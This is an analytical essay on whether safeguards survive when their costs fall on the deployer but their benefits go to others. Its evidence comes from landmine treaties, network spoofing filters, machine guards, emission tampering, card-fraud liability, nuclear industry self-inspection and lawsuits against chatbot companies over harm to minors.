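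A dud limit therefore partly protects the side using the weapon, and a bomblet that explodes on its target is also a better weapon. Even so, duds caused many casualties among allied troops and clearance workers after the fighting in the 1991 Gulf War, and clearance teams recorded more than 95,000 unexploded submunitions in the American sector of Kuwait alone. The same types of weapon were used again in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq over the next twelve years.

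One reason may be that Cold War designers, as Human Rights Watch noted, expected cluster munitions to be used against massed tanks in places where their own side would not return, so almost none of the harm from duds would fall on the side that used them. That share rose when armies began to occupy the ground they had bombed, but by then they owned hundreds of millions of bomblets.

### Treaties and the states that left them

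Other governments banned these weapons. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 prohibits anti-personnel landmines, which explode when a person steps on or disturbs them. The Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 prohibits most weapons with explosive submunitions. It exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each is heavy, finds a single target, and has electronic self-destruct and self-deactivation devices.

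On 6 March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster munitions treaty. Its government argued that it needed every available means to deter Russia. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania then gave notice on 27 June that they would leave the mine treaty, followed by Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August (Human Rights Watch, 2025). Each withdrawal took effect six months later, the last on 20 February 2026. All five governments cited the change in their security since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 (UN News, 2025). Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

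The treaties' rules partly explain the timing. A member at war can't withdraw until the war ends, so a government that fears an invasion has to leave beforehand. Ukraine was already at war and tried to "suspend" the mine treaty instead, which is unlawful according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025).

*Finland's Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push* (Zaghloul, 2026) reports that Finland plans to buy one million mines for €100 million, with contracts by late 2027 and production from 2028. Finnish leaders have said that the mines will stay in storage in peacetime, according to *Финляндия планирует нарастить арсенал противопехотных мин*, a report by the Russian radio station Говорит Москва that cites Politico. The Baltic states and Poland have promised to keep following the laws of war and protecting civilians.

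All five are still bound by an older agreement, Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. It requires mines scattered from a distance to have self-destruct and self-deactivation devices. Armies may place long-lasting mines by hand only in marked and fenced areas that soldiers monitor. These countries have given up a complete ban but kept some weaker safeguards. Nobody can yet know whether their armies would maintain the fences during an invasion.

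Mines laid to stop an invasion would lie on the defenders' own land, so most of the harm from removing this safeguard would fall on their own populations. Critics argue in a commentary on ReliefWeb that leaving the treaty could harm these countries' own citizens more than their enemies. The five governments left anyway because they believed that keeping the safeguard also put their populations in danger, and they evidently judged that an occupation would be worse.

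Most members have stayed in the two treaties. The mine treaty has 162 members, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), and the cluster munitions treaty has 112. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports no confirmed use of cluster munitions by any member since governments adopted that treaty. But few of these countries expect an invasion, and the United States, Russia and China never joined either treaty. Of the six NATO members that border Russia, only Norway remains in the mine treaty. This fits the idea that safeguards for others last until competitive pressure becomes severe, though the six countries are neighbours that consult one another, so their decisions are hardly independent.

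The treaties also make it slow to reverse course, because members must destroy their stocks. Members of the cluster munitions treaty have destroyed 179 million submunitions. Finland left the mine treaty in January 2026 but won't have new mines for at least two years. The United States had kept its old cluster munitions ahead of the 2019 ban, so Shanahan could restore them to American war plans with a memo.

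### Whether commanders' interest in reliable AI weapons protects civilians

Militaries now face similar choices about AI. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military competition in AI was not an arms race in the usual sense. Arms races involve abnormally fast growth in military spending, and AI research made up only about 0.7% of the US defence budget in 2020. But he warned of a "race to the bottom" on safety, in which commanders who think a rival is about to deploy an AI weapon may skip tests and deploy their own before it is ready.

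Scharre also writes that commanders have an opposing incentive, because they want weapons they can trust and forces they can control. Military equipment often has to survive harsher conditions than civilian products, so the armed services accept extra weight and lower performance to make it durable. A commander could lose a battle because an AI system failed in bad weather or an enemy deceived it.

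The armed services' record shows that this interest has limits. More than 5,000 American service members died in accidents outside war between 2006 and 2020, and Scharre writes that militaries regard such deaths as tragic but unavoidable. During development of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, the programme fell behind schedule and carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem. The problem later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme manager blamed a funding deadline, so the case is weak evidence about the effect of rivalry, but managers still cut tests that protected their own side.

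American submarines have had very few accidents, while Soviet and Russian ones have had many more, although a sinking threatens both crews equally. Differences in training, maintenance and discipline presumably contribute to this gap. Scharre therefore recommends better internal testing and agreements between rivals, rather than relying on commanders' self-interest alone.

A commander who insists on reliable AI weapons may still protect only some of the people at risk. The commander's own side suffers if a weapon attacks friendly troops, is taken over by an enemy hacker, fails to fire or starts an unwanted battle with a strong enemy. But if a drone attacks a bus after misidentifying it as an army truck, the passengers may be killed. The commander has wasted a weapon and may face an investigation or lose local support, but these losses are usually much smaller than the passengers'.

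Suppose, with invented figures, that a drone attacks any vehicle that its software rates as at least 70% likely to be military. It hits 95% of enemy vehicles and 4% of civilian ones. Raising the threshold to 90% means it hits only 1% of civilian vehicles, but also only 80% of enemy ones, and those it misses may kill the commander's soldiers. The software can be equally dependable at either threshold, so the commander could meet a demand for reliable weapons with either one.

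Better software could reduce both errors at once, much as Kunstmann's second fuze would have protected both the ship and the civilians. Commanders have their own reasons to pay for better software, but they have less reason to pay for a device that permanently disables a lost drone's explosives, unless their troops will have to cross the ground where it lies.

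## Measured use of network security, machine guards and emission controls

Few governments ever have to decide whether to keep a ban on mines, so ordinary safeguards give researchers many more decisions to study. Tens of thousands of organisations run networks on the internet, and each can install two similar filters, one that protects other networks and one that protects its own. Researchers can often detect which filters a network has, so they can check whether operators protect their own networks more often than other people's.

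### Two filters against forged addresses

Data crosses the internet in packets that carry the sender's and receiver's addresses. Nothing in the system guarantees that the sender's address is true, so a computer can write in someone else's. Attackers use this to flood a victim with traffic. They send small requests to many public servers with the victim's address as the sender, and the servers send their much larger replies to the victim. In 2018, such an attack hit GitHub, a site where programmers store code, with 1.35 terabits of data per second.

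An outbound filter discards any departing packet whose sender's address doesn't belong to the network it is leaving. This stops computers on that network from taking part in attacks that use forged outside addresses, but it doesn't protect the network from attacks that start elsewhere. Lone, Korczyński and colleagues (2020) point out in *SAVing the Internet* that the operator bears the cost of a filter that benefits the rest of the internet.

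An inbound filter discards packets that arrive from outside the network with a source address inside it. Deccio, Hilton and colleagues (2020), in *Behind Closed Doors*, compare such a packet to a letter whose return address is the house it is delivered to. Without the filter, outsiders can reach systems that accept only internal traffic. One target is the DNS resolver, a server that looks up the numerical address behind a website's name. An attacker sends the resolver a forged question about a bank's website, then many forged answers. If one of them matches the question before the real answer arrives, the resolver stores it and directs users to the attacker's site until the entry expires.

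The attacker normally has to guess two numbers, which have about 4.3 billion possible combinations. Deccio and colleagues reached 3,810 resolvers on which one of the numbers never changed, leaving only 65,536 possibilities. More than half of these resolvers answered only requests that seemed to come from inside the network, so an inbound filter would have made them harder to attack.

### How many networks have each filter

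Luckie, Beverly and colleagues (2019), in *Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation*, measured both filters with a program that volunteers run on their own computers. The program sends forged packets to the researchers' servers and listens for forged packets from them. In its leaflet *Spoofer*, CAIDA urges people to use the program to protect both their own network and the global internet.

The table shows how often the program found a filter missing in the year to August 2019. A network counts as missing the filter if any part of it let forged packets through. An address block is a group of neighbouring addresses within a network, and IPv4 and IPv6 are the older and newer systems of internet addresses.

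| What the program tested | Outbound filter missing | Inbound filter missing |
|---|---|---|
| IPv4 networks | 30.5% | 67.0% |
| IPv6 networks | 32.1% | 74.2% |
| IPv4 address blocks | 14.9% | 42.6% |
| IPv6 address blocks | 12.3% | 62.2% |

The IPv4 figures for outbound filters leave out computers behind a router that shares one public address among several devices, because the program can't test inbound filters there. Including those computers lowers the share of networks without an outbound filter to 25.2%. Either way, operators neglected the filter that protects themselves more than twice as often as the one that protects others.

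In *Don't Forget to Lock the Front Door!*, Korczyński, Nosyk and colleagues (2020) tested inbound filters without volunteers. In December 2019 they sent forged requests to addresses across the whole IPv4 internet and checked which resolvers acted on them. In 49% of all networks, at least part of the network let the requests in. They compared their results with the volunteers' tests of outbound filters. Of the 559 address blocks with results for both, 298 lacked only the inbound filter and 15 lacked only the outbound one.

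Deccio and colleagues tried up to 101 forged addresses on each target and got forged packets into 26,206 of 53,922 IPv4 networks, also 49%. This is a minimum, because some resolvers received a forged request but refused to answer it. Dai reports a scan of over 90% of networks that found more than 80% of those scanned open to forged packets from outside.

The gap between the two filters is probably smaller than the direct comparisons suggest. People who install a program to test for forged packets are more likely to work on networks that already have outbound filters. The comparison of 559 blocks also leaves out some well-protected blocks, because a resolver that answers only insiders can show that an inbound filter is missing but not that one is working.

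Newer data complicate the earlier findings. In the working draft *Source Address Validation Deployment Status*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) combined several methods in January 2026 and found the following for IPv4.

| Result | Outbound filter | Inbound filter |
|---|---|---|
| Networks that filtered in every test | 11.0% | 3.9% |
| Networks that filtered in some tests | 3.2% | 29.6% |
| Networks that filtered in no test | 85.8% | 66.6% |
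| Address blocks that filtered in every test | 11.2% | 24.4% |

By these figures, a larger share of networks apply the outbound filter everywhere than do so with the inbound filter, but the inbound filter covers a larger share of address blocks. Part of the contradiction arises because Wang and colleagues tested about 20 blocks per network for inbound filters and fewer than three for outbound ones, so a network had many more chances to fail the inbound test. One of their methods for outbound filters can detect only missing filters, which makes outbound filtering look rarer than it is. In IPv6, where they relied on volunteers for the outbound tests, 80.5% of networks had consistent outbound filtering and only 4.4% had consistent inbound filtering.

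Overall, inbound filters, which protect the operator's own network, are no more common than outbound filters, which protect other networks, and may well be rarer. Some large operators appear to protect other networks much better than their own. China Telecom's main network had outbound filters in 83% of the 42 blocks that Wang and colleagues tested for them, but inbound filters in only 6% of the nearly 24,000 blocks tested for those.

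### Why operators leave themselves exposed

Many operators may not know they have a problem. A standard published in 2000 recommended filtering against floods of forged traffic, and engineers have campaigned for outbound filters ever since. Inbound filters have received less attention, even though they protect the network that installs them, according to *The Closed Resolver Project*. In 88% of the networks that Deccio and colleagues got into, they reached at least one resolver that was set to serve insiders only. The administrators didn't realise that outsiders could get around this restriction.

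Publicity can't easily correct this. Luckie and colleagues publish the names of networks that let forged packets out, but they keep the inbound results private because a list of unprotected networks would help attackers.

Even an operator who knows about the gap may see little reason to close it. A missing inbound filter does harm only if an attacker also finds a weak system inside, and after a break-in people may not realise that the filter would have prevented it. The operator's share of the loss is large, but it may estimate that the missing filter adds almost nothing to the probability of an accident. Although the payment card industry's security standard already requires inbound filters, Luckie and colleagues found them missing somewhere in two thirds of networks.

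An internet provider may also get less of the filter's protection for itself than it seems to. If a forged answer sends subscribers to a fake bank website, the subscribers lose their money. The filter more clearly protects its operator when that operator is a company or university with only its own staff and machines behind it. The comparisons above don't separate these two kinds of network, so some operators that seem careless about their own security may be leaving mainly their customers at risk.

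Outbound filtering also has the advantage that equipment often does it automatically, whether or not the operator cares about others. The technical standard for cable internet includes features that tie each customer to one assigned address, and many home routers replace a forged address with their own. Luckie and colleagues think manufacturers should switch on filtering by default, because operators often believe they have it everywhere when an upgrade has left a gap.

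The effort and risk of installing filters also matter. Lone, Frik and colleagues (2022), in *Deployment of Source Address Validation by Network Operators*, asked operators why they lacked outbound filters. About 30% said they didn't know how to install them, another 30% lacked the time, and 18% feared outages or slower service. Only 6% thought filtering didn't work. But just 32 operators replied, less than 2% of those contacted, and those who did probably care more about filtering than most. An inbound filter only has to recognise the network's own addresses, so it should usually be easier to maintain, which makes effort and risk a weaker explanation for its absence.

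None of these studies measured whether operators with more competitors filter less. Price competition may well leave network engineers with less time, but their lack of time could have other causes. Some companies may benefit from missing filters, since many cloud providers sell protection against floods of traffic. Luckie and colleagues heard that US officials had planned to require outbound filters from companies that sell technology to federal agencies, until cloud providers objected that this was too hard.

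### Whether warnings help

If ignorance is the main cause, telling operators about the gap should help. Between May 2016 and December 2018, Luckie and colleagues sent 1,877 private emails to networks that had failed the outbound test, and also told them about failures of the inbound test. When the emails stopped, operators kept adding outbound filters at the same rate, but repairs to inbound filtering fell to about one a month. This suggests that operators paid more attention to warnings about their own exposure. But the evidence is thin, because the program recorded only 87 inbound repairs, and a burst of them in April 2019 didn't follow any warning.

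In April 2018, the team also began posting monthly reports to public mailing lists for network engineers, naming the networks that had failed the outbound test. Outbound repairs rose from 10.6 to 21.5 a month.

A later randomised trial by Lone, Frik and colleagues, with 2,320 operators, casts doubt on whether the reports caused that increase. The researchers emailed some operators privately. For others, they notified a national computer security team or a public mailing list. Some messages compared the operator with its peers or appealed to its sense of reciprocity. A control group received nothing.

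About 32% of the operators stopped failing the test, whether or not anyone had contacted them. Only the Brazilian mailing list showed any sign of an effect. A network could also pass because someone had switched off the device that revealed the problem, but this should have happened about equally often in every group. No similar trial appears to have tested warnings about inbound filters, which should be more effective because of operators' self-interest.

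Public promises have a mixed record as well. Operators can join MANRS, an initiative whose members commit to good security practices. In 2019, Luckie and colleagues found that 11% of 99 member networks let forged packets out in tests that the members had probably run themselves. In tests that visitors had more likely run, 25% of 108 member networks did, about the same share as for networks in general. By 2026, Wang and colleagues found consistent outbound filtering in 37.5% of member networks and 10.1% of others. Careful operators may be more likely to join, so the difference doesn't show that the promise made them filter.

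There is little sign that outbound filtering has spread on its own. Luckie and colleagues found no general improvement between 2006 and 2019. *Martians Among Us* (2025) examined 84 sets of internet measurements and found a growing number of networks passing on packets with sender addresses that should never appear on the public internet.

### Two emergency repairs in 2014

Networks can go for years without filters, but two problems in 2014 needed a quick response. One involved servers that tell other computers the time. Many accepted a command called monlist, which returns a list of the computers that recently contacted the server. The reply could be hundreds of times larger than the request, so attackers used the servers to flood their victims with these replies. The servers' owners lost some bandwidth, but the victims suffered most of the harm.

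Kührer, Hupperich and colleagues (2014, *Exit from Hell?*) joined a campaign that warned owners through national security teams, network operations centres and a public project that listed vulnerable servers. The number of servers that accepted the command fell by 92%. As Lone, Frik and colleagues note, the campaign didn't compare these channels, so nobody knows which worked. It also had no control group, and owners had reasons to act without a warning, because the attacks were in the news and used up their own bandwidth.

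In April of the same year, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a bug in software that encrypts web traffic. An attacker could send a short message and overstate its length, and the server would fill the gap in its reply with up to 64 kilobytes from its own memory. That memory could include users' passwords or the secret key that proves a website's identity. The server's owner therefore had much more to lose from Heartbleed than from monlist, although users were also at risk.

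Durumeric and colleagues (2014), in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, estimated that 24 to 55% of popular encrypted websites were vulnerable at first. Two days after disclosure, 11% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were still vulnerable. Repairs slowed after about two weeks, and about 3% remained vulnerable nearly two months after disclosure. If these figures are right, owners repaired roughly 87 to 95% of the vulnerable sites, similar to the 92% for time servers.

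Most of the popular sites that fixed Heartbleed did so within two days, whereas time servers took much longer to clean up. Luckie and colleagues also contrast the quick response to Heartbleed, which they attribute to self-defence, with the slow spread of outbound filters. But Heartbleed got enormous publicity, popular websites have more technical staff than the average time server, and updating the software was straightforward. Any of these could explain the faster response, even if it made no difference who bore the loss.

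Some site owners only partly protected themselves against Heartbleed, because they repaired the bug without replacing their secret keys. A thief who had already copied a key could go on using it. Of the popular sites that were still vulnerable after two days, 73% repaired the bug within a month, but only about 10% replaced the certificates that authenticate their keys. Of those that did, 14% kept the same key, so their new certificates gave no protection against a thief who had it. Users could learn from the news that a site had patched Heartbleed, but hardly any would have checked its certificate.

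Warnings helped more with Heartbleed than with outbound filters. About three weeks after the disclosure, Durumeric and colleagues emailed some of the operators responsible for 150,000 vulnerable machines and waited to email the rest. Within eight days, 39.5% of those emailed had begun repairs, compared with 26.8% of the others. This fits the idea that people respond to warnings about danger to themselves. But installing an update is also much easier than designing filters for a large network, which may explain why warnings helped more with Heartbleed.

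People also repair devices that endanger only others if ignoring the problem becomes inconvenient. Lone, Frik and colleagues describe a study in which internet providers restricted the connections of customers whose devices could be used to flood strangers with traffic. About 87% of these customers fixed their devices, even though the devices posed no risk to them and they could easily have ended the restriction without a repair. Luckie and colleagues suggest that operators could be held liable for attacks that leave their networks, much as some countries made banks pay for fraud. However, forged addresses make it hard to prove where an attack began.

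### Machine guards that workers bypass

Factory workers often disable installed safeguards, whereas network operators mostly fail to install them. Many machine tools have a door that keeps hands away from moving parts. A metal key on the door fits into a switch on the frame, and opening the door pulls out the key and cuts the power. A worker can defeat the switch by leaving a spare key in it, so that the machine keeps running with the door open. The guard protects the person working at the machine, who could lose fingers without it.

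In 2006, the federation of German accident insurers (HVBG) published a survey on the bypassing of protective devices in metalworking. The federation estimated that people had bypassed about 37% of the devices, either permanently or for particular tasks, and attributed about a quarter of machine accidents to bypassed devices.

The 37% figure comes from questionnaires, not from inspections of randomly chosen machines. People who know about workplace safety may remember the worst workshops best, which would make the estimate too high. Workers also hide what they do from safety staff, which would make it too low. The figure is therefore stronger evidence that bypassing was common than that the rate was exactly 37%.

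Workers bypassed guards mainly because the guards got in the way. They needed to watch a cut up close, clear away metal shavings or adjust a part while the machine was moving, and some machines had no safe mode for these jobs. Bypassing the guard made the work faster and more convenient. Designers can now use a checklist in the international standard ISO 14119 to assess whether each task would be easier, faster or more precise without the guard. If it would, they should change the machine so that workers have less reason to bypass the guard.

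The danger is easy to underestimate because each bypass is usually harmless. Suppose, with invented figures, that a worker reaches into a machine 40 times a day, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of injury each time. The worker would go more than ten years on average before being injured, but the chance of an injury would still be about 8% in each year of 220 working days. Every shift without an accident makes the guard seem less necessary, while the extra time it takes is obvious from the first day.

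The survey didn't compare factories that had many competitors with factories that had few. Pressure to produce more is a plausible cause of bypassing, but a worker who wants an easier shift has a motive to bypass guards even in a company with no rivals. It is also unclear who chose to bypass the guards. Some workers decide to do it themselves, while others have a supervisor who expects more output than they can produce with the guard door closed. In the second case, the supervisor benefits from the bypass and the worker gets hurt.

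### Emission controls that truck owners remove

Diesel pickup trucks in the United States have filters that catch soot and chemical systems that break down nitrogen oxides, gases that irritate the lungs and help form smog. The owner pays for this equipment, but almost all the benefit goes to other people. Removing it is illegal under federal law, though owners can do so by cutting it out and reprogramming the engine's computer not to detect the missing parts.

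In *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020), the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that owners had tampered with the emission controls on more than 550,000 trucks in about ten years, or roughly 15% of the diesel pickups that originally had them. Over their lifetimes, these trucks would emit an extra 570,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 5,000 tons of soot.

The agency added up evidence from its investigations of companies that sold the parts and software, rather than inspecting a sample of trucks. It had investigated only some of the sellers, so the true number could be considerably higher. But a sale doesn't prove the buyer installed the product, and some owners may have bought more than one.

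Owners remove emission controls to get more power, use less fuel and avoid expensive repairs. A blocked soot filter can put a truck out of service, and a replacement can cost thousands of dollars. Competition may push haulage and farming businesses to cut costs this way, but many owners use their trucks privately and have no rivals. The software's sellers also compete, but the EPA's figures can't show whether that competition made removal cheaper and therefore more common.

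The 37% figure for machine guards and the 15% figure for trucks measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that people take less care of themselves than of others. The German figure includes devices that people bypassed for a few minutes at a time, while the American one counts lasting changes to whole vehicles. Bypassing a door switch also takes seconds and almost no money, but altering a truck takes tools and money. In both cases, though, people removed a safeguard that took time or money from them every day, and workers bypassed the guards even though they had a large personal stake in them.

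### Inspectors with competitors nearby

One large study does measure competition between garages that test car emissions. Many US states require regular tests to find cars that pollute too much, and New York lets private garages carry them out and decide which cars pass. A false pass harms the people who breathe the exhaust, while the garage risks only a penalty if officials catch it. Drivers want their cars to pass and can choose where to go, so a strict garage may lose business.

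*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million emissions tests from more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed, which gave them a reason to be lenient. New garages seemed to use leniency to attract their first customers.

The law limited what garages could charge for a test, so they couldn't simply compete on price, and leniency was one of the few other ways to win customers. If garages had been free to set their prices, competition might have had a weaker effect. A company that chooses among competing auditors for its AI models could put them under similar pressure, particularly if it cares more about passing than about the fee.

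Bennett and colleagues counted passes and failures but couldn't see whether an inspector had cheated on a particular test. Areas with many garages might have newer or better-maintained cars, which would pass more often under honest inspectors too. The researchers allowed for differences between vehicles, but a car's recorded age and model don't show how well it has been maintained. Garages in busy areas might also do more repairs before a test, so more cars would deserve to pass. Neither explanation accounts as easily for why garages with more competitors lost more of the customers they failed, although drivers with more choice may also switch more often for other reasons.

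## What happened when the cost was moved onto the deployer

Comparing inbound and outbound network filters can't isolate the effect of who bears the loss, because the filters differ in other ways too. The evidence is clearer when a safeguard stays the same and a law, contract or court changes who pays if it is missing, because researchers can compare behaviour before and after. They still have to ask what else changed, since such changes often follow a scandal, which can alter behaviour on its own.

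### Disputed withdrawals from cash machines

In the 1980s, American and British banks ran similar cash machines under different rules. In one American case, a customer denied making a withdrawal, the bank's experts said she must have made it, and the court believed her. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, then required banks to refund disputed withdrawals unless they could prove that the customer was cheating. Anderson's *Why Cryptosystems Fail* describes how British banks instead told customers that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative had robbed them.

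The American rule led some customers to make false claims, but these cost the average bank only about $15,000 a year. The rule also gave banks a reason to improve their security, for example by installing video cameras. British banks had less reason to look for faults. They argued that a computer problem would produce disputed withdrawals all over the country, so withdrawals near a customer's home had to be the customer's fault. But bank employees who stole cards and PINs also used machines near the customer's home. Because branches sent complainants away, the banks had no central record that could have revealed the pattern.

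In June 1992, a British minister said that errors affected at most two in three million cash machine transactions. After hundreds of customers sued, the figure rose in stages to 1 in 34,000. Anderson guessed 1 in 10,000. At that rate, someone who used a cash machine every week for 50 years would have about a one in four chance of a problem.

British banks spent more on security than American ones. In *Security Economics* (2012), Anderson recalls that this puzzled him until the economist Hal Varian suggested moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. British banks had become lazy and careless, and an epidemic of fraud followed. If Varian was right, a deployer's share of the loss affects how well it spends its safety budget as well as how large that budget is.

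This comparison is suggestive at best, because Anderson was advising the customers who were suing and his paper doesn't give comparable fraud rates for the two countries. American banks also left gaps in their security despite their liability. At least 1,000 of them processed their own transactions, but by late 1990 only 300 of their processing centres had installed the recommended device for hiding PINs from the banks' own programmers.

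### The American card-fraud rule of 2015

A later change in the United States is much better documented. The magnetic stripe on a payment card gives the same data for every purchase, so a thief who copies it can make a working counterfeit. A chip produces new data each time. American shops had little reason to buy terminals that could read chips, because the bank that issued the card usually bore the losses from counterfeit cards.

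The card networks left upgrading to chip technology optional, but from 1 October 2015 they charged the shop for the loss from a counterfeit card if the bank had issued a chip card and the shop couldn't read chips. If both sides had upgraded, or neither had, the bank still paid.

*The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States* (Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas, 2018) compares a year before the change with the year after it. Merchants' fraud losses on in-person purchases without a PIN rose sixfold as a share of sales. Merchants lost more than $900 per $1 million of purchases made with the stripe, but about $2 per $1 million made with the chip. This gap shows what a shop could save by buying a chip terminal, but it doesn't measure how much fraud the chip prevents, because most of the gap comes from the rule itself.

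Shops responded quickly. Visa (2019) counted 392,000 locations that accepted chip cards in September 2015 and 3.7 million in June 2019. *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018) reports that chip payments rose from 3.2% of in-person card payments by value in 2015 to 26.4% in 2016. The card networks had announced the date of the cost shift at least three years earlier, so the speed of the change after that date suggests that the cost mattered more than the information. Some shops had wanted to upgrade sooner but had to pay for fraud while they waited for someone to certify their terminals.

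The effect on fraud is less clear. Gerdes and colleagues found that in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote fraud, such as online purchases with stolen card numbers, rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. In American Banker's *Common knowledge was wrong*, the card networks denied that chips had pushed criminals online, while the head of a merchants' group thought there was a connection. The Kansas City Fed (2025) found no significant rise in the rate of remote debit card fraud immediately after the change.

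Visa reported that by March 2019 the value of counterfeit fraud had fallen by 87% at shops that had upgraded and by 62% overall. Visa had promoted the change and co-owns the chip standard, so it had an interest in good results. In *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States After the Migration*, Hayashi (2025) found no fall in the rate of counterfeit fraud for debit cards on networks like Visa's and Mastercard's. Visa's figures include credit cards and stop in early 2019, so both findings could be right. Counterfeit debit fraud persisted partly because American cards still have a magnetic stripe, which criminals can copy. In 2023, in-person fraud on these debit networks cost 14.2 cents per $100 spent, compared with 1 cent on Australian cards, according to the Kansas City Fed.

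The card networks delayed moving the cost onto fuel stations, first until 2017 and then until 2020, because converting pumps was slow and expensive, according to American Banker's *EMV's proving its mettle in counterfeit reduction*. Hayashi and colleagues found that fraud charged to fuel stations rose anyway, probably because criminals were exploiting the magnetic stripe while it still worked.

Banks left out a safeguard that would have protected them. A PIN stops a thief from using a stolen card, and in 2015 in-person payments made without a PIN had more than three times the fraud rate of payments and cash withdrawals made with one. Issuing banks generally bore the loss from stolen Visa cards, but they issued chip credit cards that required only a signature. A common explanation at the time was that customers who had to remember a PIN would use another bank's card instead. If so, the banks'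 concern about losing business outweighed their interest in preventing fraud.

The distribution of debit-card losses has changed greatly since then. The dollar amounts below are calculated from percentages in the Federal Reserve's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs*, which covers larger banks and includes remote purchases.

| Who bore the fraud loss | Per $10,000 spent in 2011 | Per $10,000 spent in 2023 |
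|---|---|---|
| Merchants | $3.00 | $8.80 |
| Banks that issued the cards | $4.70 | $5.00 |
| Cardholders | $0.10 | $3.80 |
| Total | $7.80 | $17.60 |

Fraud more than doubled, but the banks' losses hardly changed. Online shopping accounts for part of this, since merchants generally pay for remote fraud. The Merchants Payments Coalition, a lobby group for shops, blames the networks in *Visa, Mastercard Push Fraud Costs Onto Merchants*. The banks decide whether a card has a stripe or needs a PIN, yet they now bear less than a third of the loss. The 2015 rule gave shops a strong reason to buy terminals but gave banks no new reason to fix the weaknesses that only they could fix.

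### Nuclear plants after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania. The owner lost the reactor and faced a clean-up that eventually cost about $1 billion. The accident also threatened every other nuclear company, because one more failure could turn the public and the government against all of them. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* takes its title from this situation. Federal law already made the companies share some of the damage from any accident, but only up to $5 million per reactor. The accident mainly changed how large they believed their own share of the loss would be.

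Nine months later, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a US commission studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies and described its methods in *Changing Business as Usual*. A team of about 20 people inspected each site every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from other companies for that inspection only. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks at the site and up to two more on the report.

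Once a year, INPO's president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 companies and revealed every plant's grade, from 1 (best) to 5. About 40% of plants got a 1. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot, and a 5 led to a shutdown. The industry's insurer also charged companies less to insure their own plants if the grades were good, and it required companies to belong to INPO or show that they had equivalent oversight.

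INPO's authority also depended on the government. From 1984, its inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees were sleeping on the job. The owner's response didn't satisfy them. INPO's concerns led the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, to order the plant to shut down. An INPO panel then condemned the owner's plan for restarting it, and several top executives lost their jobs.

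Emergency shutdowns became much rarer over the following decades. The commission reports that the rate of radiation accidents fell to a sixth of its 1980s level, and it partly credits INPO. But The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* attributes the improvement to anti-nuclear campaigners who learned to find faults in plants, and to the stricter regulation that followed the accident. Since every American plant came under both INPO and the stricter rules, nobody can separate their effects. Inspection by rivals also didn't catch everything. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid. The plant's owner had earlier persuaded the regulator to let it postpone an inspection.

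These companies also faced little of the competitive pressure that AI labs do. In 1979, most American electricity companies were regional monopolies, so a company that closed a plant for repairs didn't lose customers to a rival. Many states later opened their electricity markets to competition. The economist Catherine Hausman compared plants before and after companies sold them into those markets and found no sign that safety had got worse. By some measures it had improved. One likely reason is that a plant earns nothing while it is shut, and a well-maintained plant shuts down less often. Competition may therefore do little to weaken a safeguard that also keeps the product on sale.

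### Chatbots and minors

Lawsuits have begun to move costs onto AI companies. In February 2024, a 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself after months of intense conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. His mother sued the company on 22 October 2024. The same day, the company announced stronger protections for users under 18 and described a pop-up that directed users to a suicide helpline. Two more families sued in December, and within days the company announced parental controls and a separate model for teenagers.

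In May 2025, a federal judge refused to dismiss the first case. The largest change came that October, when Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November. The company said under-18s made up less than 10% of its users, so the safeguard cost it a noticeable but bearable part of its business. In January 2026, Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle with several families.

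OpenAI responded similarly but faster. The parents of a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT sued on 26 August 2025. That day OpenAI said it would introduce parental controls, and it did so on 29 September. The parents also alleged that the company had cut months of safety testing to a week to release a model before Google. OpenAI denied responsibility for the death.

The companies added protections after the deaths and mostly after the suits, but the suits weren't the only pressure. The first Character.AI suit came with heavy press coverage. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer law, demanded information from seven companies about chatbots and children. In October, California passed a law on companion chatbots, and senators introduced a bill to ban them for minors the day before Character.AI announced its own ban. Meta restricted its chatbots'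 conversations with teenagers in August 2025, after Reuters revealed internal rules that had allowed "sensual" chats with children. No wrongful-death suit had forced Meta to act, so publicity and political pressure can sometimes be enough.

These cases were also unusually easy to bring because the victims were identifiable, their families found the conversations, and it was clear from the records which company's system had produced them.

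### Sexualised images on Grok

Regulators rather than grieving families took the lead in the case of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In late December 2025, users of the social network X, which xAI owned, began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had once sued, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. The estimate doesn't show how many of the images depicted real people without their consent.

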